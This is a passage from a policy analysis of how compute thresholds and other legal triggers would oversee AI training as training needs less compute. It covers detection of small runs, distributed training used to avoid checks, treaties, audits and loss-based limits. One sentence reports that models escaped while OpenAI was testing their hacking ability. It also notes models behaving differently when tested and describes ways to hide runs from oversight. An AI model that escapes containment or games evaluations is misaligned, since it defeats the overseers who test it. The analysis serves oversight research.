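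In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen agree that the checks are feasible, though not cheap. They recommend pings run by an independent body, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They expect such a system to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to its weaknesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would pursue the leads, is a likely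 bottleneck. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bureau's resources are so limited that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

Even a perfect location check would do little about a low-compute run, because it shows which country a chip is in but not what the chip is doing. The committee's bill covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to a group in California using chips bought there. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the draft excludes consumer hardware, which is where training would end up if the compute needed fell far enough. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A licence would identify the operator, but the regulator would still need to know which operators to worry about.

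### How small can a run get before it disappears?

One H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 useful FLOP in 90 days. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days. The rental costs in the table assume $1.44 per chip-hour, the price at which a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Rental cost | What an outsider would notice |
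|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $100 million | A large data centre, which few companies can fill |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $10 million | A major cloud customer |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $1 million | Stops standing out: one customer among many |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | $100,000 | A small customer, or four servers in a server room |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $10,000 | Fits in an office: a single computer |

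The boundaries are approximate. A few hundred chips is about what a well-equipped university shares among its whole faculty, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written shortly after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. A cloud company that investigated every customer of that size would end up investigating universities and ordinary start-ups. Servers usually hold eight H100s and draw up to about 10 kilowatts each, so 32 chips need far more power and cooling than a normal office has, while three draw little more power than a kettle. A developer who can wait a year needs only a quarter of the chips in the table.

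The cluster reporting rule in Biden's order would not have covered any run in the table, because it applied only to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, and the largest run needs a third of that.

The table also shows that hardware oversight can keep working after a legal threshold has failed. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, 7 × 10^25 FLOP, is below California's threshold, but a run that size still takes 25,000 H100s about twelve weeks. No cloud company would overlook a customer using that many chips. If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, the compute has to fall a hundredfold before the run looks like an ordinary customer's. At the rates discussed earlier, that takes between 13 months and 4.2 years, and shrinking the run until its hardware fits in an office takes twice as long. These times would be longer if the best efficiency gains appear mainly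 in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past methods.

A new paradigm could skip the intermediate rows. The central estimate for a brain-like learner is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which requires about 200 H100s for three months. In that case, regulators would not see the dangerous run, and no gradual fall in compute requirements would have warned them.

### Verifying what developers report, and finding what they don't

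Regulators need a way to check the FLOP totals they receive. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the options in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They distinguish developers who underreport their compute from those who report nothing.

One proposal for checking a declared run is to compare independent estimates of its compute. A developer can calculate the total from the chips and hours it used, or from the model's parameters and training data. A regulator can add a third estimate from the electricity bill. Honest calculations can differ by a factor of two, but a gap of more than ten would suggest a false report. A factor of two still matters near a threshold, because estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model fall on either side of Europe's 10^25. The Commission already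 has the legal power to demand the necessary documents from the developer, but a developer that falsified all of them consistently could pass.

Cloud records would provide a check that the developer doesn't control, unless the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same firm. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks has probably run a large training job. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours used gives an upper limit on the job's size. Erben and colleagues think using these records is technically feasible but legally difficult, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records to show they had complied.

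Undeclared runs are harder to oversee because the regulator doesn't know whom to ask. Erben and colleagues discuss finding them through customer checks, a map of large clusters, reports of big chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. They say detection is practical because relatively few organisations have clusters large enough to exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, many more organisations would have large enough clusters. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to train a brain-like AI, and a map of every cluster with 200 chips would include many harmless ones.

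Two of the methods in the study depend much less on the size of the run. Scaling laws allow a regulator to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, and Erben and colleagues propose using this to spot false reports. A developer with a much better algorithm would be flagged even if its report were true, because its model would score too well for the FLOP it declared. A regulator worried about low-compute AI would want to investigate that model, but the mismatch would only appear once someone had trained the model and made it available for testing.

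The other method is to protect whistleblowers. An employee can report a secret project with 200 chips as easily as one with 200,000, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. But a ten-person group that believes in its work may have no one willing to report it.

The most thorough scheme would build the counting of operations into the chips. Ansari describes designs in which small security circuits on each chip track its operations and stop the chip when its allowance runs out. In one design, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. H100s already have performance counters, but these are meant for finding faults and software can access them, so a determined owner could probably get around them.

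Time is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years for them to become common, a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year over that period, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23, which 5 to 77 H100s could do in 90 days. A meter on every chip could still count such a run, while a single provider's cloud bill could not. But inspectors would have to track individual computers instead of data centres, and people who owned older chips without meters could do the same training on those.

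### Spreading one run over many places

Developers can divide a training run among several sites, which is called *decentralised* or *distributed training*. This is difficult because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre. Researchers are working on methods that exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind has published leading work on these methods, and Barnett notes that large companies and smaller groups continue to publish on them.

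Developers have ordinary reasons to want to spread training across sites. Hyperdimensional points out that a company may find it easier to get two gigawatts of power in five places than ten gigawatts in one, and that universities could pool their small clusters. This broad interest makes progress likely. But the same methods would let a developer use several providers and stay below each one's limit for customer checks. The essay argues that people who want to avoid the checks can use any published limit to work out how small to keep each part. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

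In 2024 nobody knew whether a large training run would work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. Hyperdimensional called the extreme case, training spread over millions of home computers, unlikely. Splitting a run across sites also gives a regulator more chances to notice it, since each site has its own staff, bills and network traffic.

Barnett writes that governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. They could also encourage small buyers to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them, which would keep the hardware in fewer places. All of these measures would reduce privacy or convenience, and he concedes that a capable adversary might disguise its traffic.

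Decentralised training matters most for runs between about 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, which are too big for one inconspicuous cluster but may fit into several. Smaller runs do not need to be divided. As the compute needed for training falls, splitting a run across sites becomes an easier way to avoid oversight. With 320 H100s at each site, a developer would need a hundred sites to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, but only ten to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in the same time.

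### Treaties with very low limits

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop AI development, not only be informed about it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose that ability. The regime he has in mind would ban large training runs, restrict research, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip. It would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the limit are harmless.

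Falling compute needs can break both cloud and chip oversight, so Barnett expects this form of control to fail eventually if the trend continues. Smuggling makes the problem worse, because smuggled chips have no reliable paperwork and a secret stockpile too small for a dangerous run this year can be large enough after two more years of better algorithms. Barnett rates the spread of chips and advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, and new paradigms as almost impossible. Since nobody can say in advance how much progress is too much, he wants governments to start tracking chips now.

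Barnett's conclusion is strongest for a ban. A government that fears extinction needs to know that no dangerous run is taking place, so even one hidden cluster defeats the purpose. He acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring may matter less for rules based on legal liability or reporting of safety results. California can learn a lot from the companies that report even if it misses a few that don't. But any rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could fail because of one miss, whatever its legal form.

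Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

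The treaty's limits are strict by today's standards. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both already available to download, took several times more compute than it would allow. Someone could still use 16 unmonitored chips, which together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the useful speed of an H100.

| Training run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP, Byrnes's forecast for a brain-like system | 9 days |
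| 10^22, where the treaty would require approval | 18 days |
| 6 × 10^23, central estimate for a brain-like learner | 3 years |
| 10^24, the treaty's ban | 5 years |

The treaty would hold up reasonably well if the central estimate is right, because a group would have to wait three years to finish the training run or coordinate a dozen hidden clusters to finish it in three months. It would do nothing to stop a run as small as Byrnes forecasts, which a single permitted cluster could complete before an inspector had any reason to visit.

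Even without a new paradigm, the cluster limit would have to shrink. Scher and colleagues say that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size at which clusters need monitoring must also fall threefold a year to give the same assurance. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would reach a single chip after two and a half years, or after 14 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year and eight months if they improved sixtyfold. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in monitored training and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence that someone had broken the research rules.

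They acknowledge that weaknesses remain. One is a sudden jump in efficiency, such as the transformer, which cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. They think other paradigms would probably need far less compute, and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

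Other proposals would let an institution lower the limits over time. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency receives reports of computation directly from the hardware and can cut the permitted amount to compensate for better algorithms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also expect any fixed threshold to be out of date soon, so they want regulators to run a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known score with less compute than before. This works if efficiency improves in published steps. After a sudden thousandfold drop in the compute needed, regulators would learn that the threshold was too high only by testing a model it should have stopped.

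The disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP has intensified this debate. In a LessWrong post, backslashN considers Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be close to dangerous. Another participant in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The table of cluster sizes supports this conclusion better than it supports backslashN's fear. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP is still a very large project, but each year of progress reduces the compute needed from a lower starting point than people had thought.

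### Research needs chips too

Someone has to discover an efficient algorithm before anyone can use it, and discovery takes experiments. If those experiments needed large clusters, governments could monitor the experiments even if the final training run needed little compute.

The available evidence suggests that many algorithmic advances don't need much compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which fit in one server.

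The transformer's inventors at Google, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs to train all the models for their paper. One H100 could repeat that training in 28 hours. Other advances need many chips but hardly any operations. The inventors of ZeRO, a method that divides a model's memory among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. They had to show that it worked on a large cluster, but they didn't need to train a model to the end. A limit on cluster size would have stopped them, but a limit on total FLOP would not have. Nine of the 36 advances used a negligible number of operations.

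Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about export controls, since rival countries probably have enough chips for algorithmic research. If so, the controls may limit how large a model a rival can train this year, but not how quickly it learns to train models with less compute.

His figures probably understate the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, follow-up work that tested the idea at a larger scale, and everything companies kept secret. But researchers under a cap would plan their experiments more carefully and might turn to methods that need little compute, which is the outcome a regulator would least want.

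The trend is more encouraging for oversight. Among advances that used a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP needed grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, the median advance would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and take 10^24 FLOP. A cloud provider would be able to see experiments that big, and caps at that level might slow progress. But the data cover improvements to large language models made by people with growing budgets, so they are weak evidence about someone looking for a different kind of algorithm with a few dozen chips.

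Cloud bills have one advantage over legal thresholds, because they cover every chip-hour, including trial runs. The 160 full-length trials imagined earlier for a brain-like learner would take about 2,600 H100s running continuously for three years. A provider that added up chip-hours would notice that much use, even though the final run used only 200 H100s. A group that found the settings in five trials would use about as much compute as it takes to train a small commercial model.

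### What a successful system would use

Someone who has trained a dangerous model with little compute may still need many chips to use it widely. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) that running models takes about two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023. A company that wants millions of customers will need data centres, however little compute it used for training.

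The number of chips needed to run brain-like AI depends on the same uncertain figure as the training estimates. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, it takes two and a half H100s, and ten thousand copies take 25,000. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second, ten thousand copies take 2,500. Either way, an AI workforce of that size would be hard to hide in rented data centres. Regulators could therefore see some dangers that require scale, such as a company quietly replacing most of its researchers with AI.

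They would see them late, though. The model would already exist, and one copy doing one harmful job would look like any other small workload. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to detect forbidden uses on every cluster able to run it, or verify that chips run only approved models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it, so he thinks preventing the training would be far easier.

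### Accounting for all of a company's compute

A regulator could also look at how a company uses all its chips, rather than how much compute went into each model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes such a scheme, designed to verify that companies have deliberately slowed AI development by moving compute away from making models more capable.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours, the type of chip, the person responsible and the data or code involved. It would convert the hours for different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. *Capabilities* work would include any experiment, training or data generation that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish each category's share of the total, and an outside auditor would check the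 figures.

In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities work takes 66% of the compute, including a small part that both serves customers and produces training data. Serving customers takes another 19%. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

These accounts would cover most of what FLOP thresholds leave out, such as trial runs, discarded synthetic data and models for internal use. A company would gain nothing by training several small models instead of one large one or by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

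Audits might not reveal a low-compute run inside a large company. Dean and Larsen estimate that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead them. For a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, almost enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period would need less than a thousandth of the company's chips, well within that error.

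Another part of the proposal does better. Each report would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the non-capabilities category, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. Suppose this company spends 4% of its compute, or 20,000 chips, on such projects, and someone has wrongly filed a secret training run among them. The table shows the chance that the run would appear in at least one of the six reports published over about 90 days.

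| Secret run | H100s | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 95% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 25% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3% |

Selecting a project only gives the auditor a reason to examine it, and the company would write the project's description. Still, random sampling could find a training run about as small as those that go unnoticed among cloud customers, because the auditor would be searching one company's list of projects instead of an entire industry.

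Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will misclassify capabilities work or do it on chips left out of the accounts. They suggest that companies first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial statements. An executive who signed a false report could then face liability similar to that for misstating profits.

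Better algorithms also let developers achieve more with a given share of compute. Cutting the share used for capabilities work from 66% to 20% is a 3.3-fold reduction. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, developers would offset that cut in 13 months, or in about six months if it fell tenfold a year. The cut's effect would last longer if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms, but Barnett's study of the 36 advances gives little reason to count on that.

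The scheme also needs a company with accounts to audit. A ten-person group renting 200 H100s would have no auditor or safety framework, and its cloud provider would know only that it paid its bills.

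## What other triggers could laws use, and would they work if little compute were needed?

Lawmakers and AI companies have suggested several triggers that don't count compute, so better algorithms don't weaken them directly. They depend on what a model can do, how large its developer is, how the model compares with its rivals, or whether an official has designated it. Most need information that only the developer has, and a regulator can't ask for it without knowing the developer exists.

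### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could impose extra duties on a developer when tests show that its model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help or guiding a novice through the laboratory steps for growing a virus. The duties would then be the same for a model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP as for one trained with 10^27 FLOP, if both showed the ability.

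Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes the case for a capability-based trigger in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She points out that developers can shrink a capable model by distilling it, storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them, so two models with the same abilities can fall under different rules. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, to define frontier models by the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk and to update the definition regularly. Europe's legal condition of "high-impact capabilities" is already a trigger of this kind, although in practice the FLOP count mostly determines which models are covered.

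A developer can't know whether the law covers a model until someone has tested it. A regulator could require tests of every model, but that would include more than a million on Hugging Face alone, most of which nobody would consider dangerous. Testing for hacking ability is also risky. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was testing them, and a university laboratory would probably contain such a test less well than OpenAI did.

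Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is evidence that it lacks one. Fine-tuning and longer reasoning let s1 solve twice as many competition problems as its starting model, so tests of the starting model alone would have underestimated what it could do with these changes. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects future models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to work less well.

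Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A statute that named a particular test would need amending whenever models approached full marks, so an official body would have to choose the tests, as Lopes Maldonado proposes. California would also need more people to run them. Ziosi and colleagues say the state has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models even for the companies that SB 53 already covers.

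A law could also use the harm a model threatens to cause as its trigger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would have to show that a model could cause that much harm before anyone was hurt, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The draft also sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for frontier models, so a model trained with less compute might never come before a court.

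### The argument over pretraining loss

Pachocki's own proposal uses a measure that a developer can take much earlier than a test of hacking or biology. He wants companies to compare their models by log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss described earlier. The model reads text that it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

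log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The limits would be an industry standard, but lawmakers could adopt the same limits.

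Loss is an attractive trigger because it measures what training achieved, regardless of how much compute it used. A model that matched a leading model's predictions with a thousandth of the training compute would have the same loss. Developers can also measure loss repeatedly during training, so a regulator could learn that a model was approaching a limit before training finished.

A limit must also account for how fast loss falls. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's models before February 2026, going from GPT-4.5's score of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years. At the rate since then, which is about seven times faster, it would take a little over thirteen months. A legislature that set a limit of 0.70 in 2025 based on the earlier trend would have expected models to reach it in the 2030s.

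The new rate may not last, though. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, starting with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. If that is right, METR's steep line shows a company catching up, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The models before and after GPT-4o also divide text into tokens differently, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

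Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed Pachocki's openness, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table shows the pairs of losses and scores reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

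| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable, because each company uses its own test text and units. Within OpenAI's line, reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points while loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress in between.

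Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A lawmaker could therefore treat a low loss as a reason to examine a model, but not a high loss as a reason to leave one alone. Raw FLOP counts have the same weakness, but California's count includes reinforcement learning, which adds at least something to the total for a model like o3.

Kaplan has two further objections, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers could avoid a limit with almost no downside by changing how they train so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. Kaplan also thinks a pretraining limit would encourage extra reinforcement learning, which is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model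 earns its rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report an average loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 would report 0.69, which is in the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would still need a shared test text that none had trained on, and a neutral body would probably have to write it and keep it secret.

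Loss and capability scores show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, and finds that METR's *time horizon*, which tracks how long a task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's loss changed pace only in 2026, and two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break. On 5 December, METR suggested that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is right, any legal test score would need a stated token budget, because the ranking of two models could depend on how long each was allowed to reason.

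A loss limit would catch some low-compute models, because it would still work if language-model pretraining became more efficient, the gradual improvement that makes a FLOP threshold less effective. It would not catch gains from reinforcement learning or long reasoning. It also would not apply to the brain-like learner that Steven Byrnes expects, because a system that learns mostly from its own experience has no pretraining on text to measure.

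Kaplan would publish loss figures along with three other measurements: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly thinks the share of model development done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Kaplan also wants independent auditors to check the figures inside the laboratories, because outsiders can't access unreleased models.

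### Rules aimed at companies

A law can also cover companies above a certain size and apply to every model they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and suggest annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Regulators can find spending and revenue in companies' existing audited accounts, and a company knows long in advance whether it will exceed a threshold such as $1 billion a year.

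American laws use company size differently. California's revenue test only narrows the group of developers that its FLOP threshold already covers. Lopes Maldonado reports that Illinois's law and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from U.S. House members, match California's definitions. Anthropic's proposed federal framework combines the two tests in the same way.

Suppose an efficient developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research and trains its best model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have no obligations under California's law or Anthropic's framework, but a rule based on spending alone would cover it and all its models. That rule would also have covered the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, without anyone needing to know how much compute they took.

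Research spending is a better trigger than revenue for a laboratory that has no products yet. Byrnes thinks developers of brain-like AI may not need customers, and a well-funded company could reach dangerous abilities before selling anything. But a spending test could needlessly cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software, so the law would need to say which research counts. A company could also spread its work among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. California prevents this in its revenue test by including affiliates.

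A company rule also allows duties that don't depend on any single training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for federal legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. The embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. An embedded evaluator might hear about a secret project using 200 chips, which wouldn't show up in a company's FLOP totals and could easily be missed in its compute accounts.

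None of this covers a small group. Ten researchers renting 200 H100s all year at $1.44 an hour would pay about $2.5 million for the chips. With salaries of $500,000 each, they would spend about $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion in Anthropic's test. Lowering the limit to $5 million would formally cover them, but it would also cover a great many start-ups that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

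### Thresholds that follow the largest model

To keep the number of covered models roughly constant, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that this kind of rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while fixed thresholds would cover more new models every year. The rule would also answer the complaint that Europe's threshold covers too many ordinary models.

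Such a threshold rises as companies build larger models, so it would miss more low-compute AI over time. If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 is the largest total, the threshold is a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25. That covers an Opus 4 model, by his estimate, but not an ordinary model at 2 × 10^25. Once Anthropic finishes the run he expects to take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26. It would then no longer cover the Opus model, or a repeat of Fable 5.0 trained with 10^26 FLOP, although neither would have become less capable.

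In the gradual case, if the largest training run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the ratio between them grows 12-fold a year. A capability that first needed the largest run would fall below a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest run in about 11 months. It would take 2.1 years to fall below a threshold fixed at the same initial level.

Companies would also have trouble knowing where the threshold was, since rivals keep their training compute secret. A regulator could collect the totals and publish the threshold, but that would reveal the leader's training compute. One very large run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every rival from the rules.

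The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, however much compute it used, so it would include a frontier model trained with little compute. But the standard rises as the best models improve, so a model can fall below it and still be dangerous. If a model released in January could help someone make a biological weapon, a model with the same ability in December would be just as dangerous, but by then it might be well behind the best models. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by about three months, so on a strict reading most of them would fall outside the definition even as they caught up with every dangerous ability the leading models had shown.

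### Singling out individual models

The European Commission can designate a model that no automatic rule covers. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute or signs of it such as cost and energy use, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the numbers of business users and ordinary users. The test results can cover how independently the model works and which tools it has. A model's reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

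These criteria suit low-compute models better than any FLOP threshold does. The Commission could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP because of its hacking scores alone. The annex mentions biological sequences as a kind of input, although narrow genome models remain outside the class. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. But it has had the power to fine providers only since August, and a designation needs evidence strong enough to survive a challenge, so the lack of designations is weak evidence of whether the criteria would work.

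The United States has acted against individual models faster and with fewer rules. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

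These actions show that a government can stop the sale of a named model at once, without a FLOP threshold. But developers could not have known from any statute that their model would be withdrawn for 19 days. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to *The Information*. Other companies therefore can't tell which features of a model would lead to the same treatment, or prepare for it.

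Both approaches depend on officials noticing the model. They noticed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because the companies were already famous, and in Europe a member of the scientific panel might notice a smaller model from its published test scores. Officials would have no such signs of an unreleased model from an unknown group. Designating an open-weight model can place duties on whoever released it and discourage companies from hosting it, but thousands of people may have downloaded it by then.

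### Why keep a FLOP number at all?

Lawmakers could still use a FLOP floor as a simple first filter, with developers below it having to do nothing unless an official asks. Unlike the other triggers, it lets developers work out in advance whether they fall below it, without an evaluator, an official decision or knowledge of what other companies are doing. Developers below the floor also avoid the cost of testing.

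The saving is largest for small developers. If a serious set of tests for dangerous abilities cost $100,000 (an illustrative figure), testing would raise the costs of different runs by very different percentages at the chip prices used earlier.

| Training run | Cost of compute | Cost of tests as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 0.1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 1% |
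| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 10% |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | $600,000 | 17% |
| 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 | 100% |

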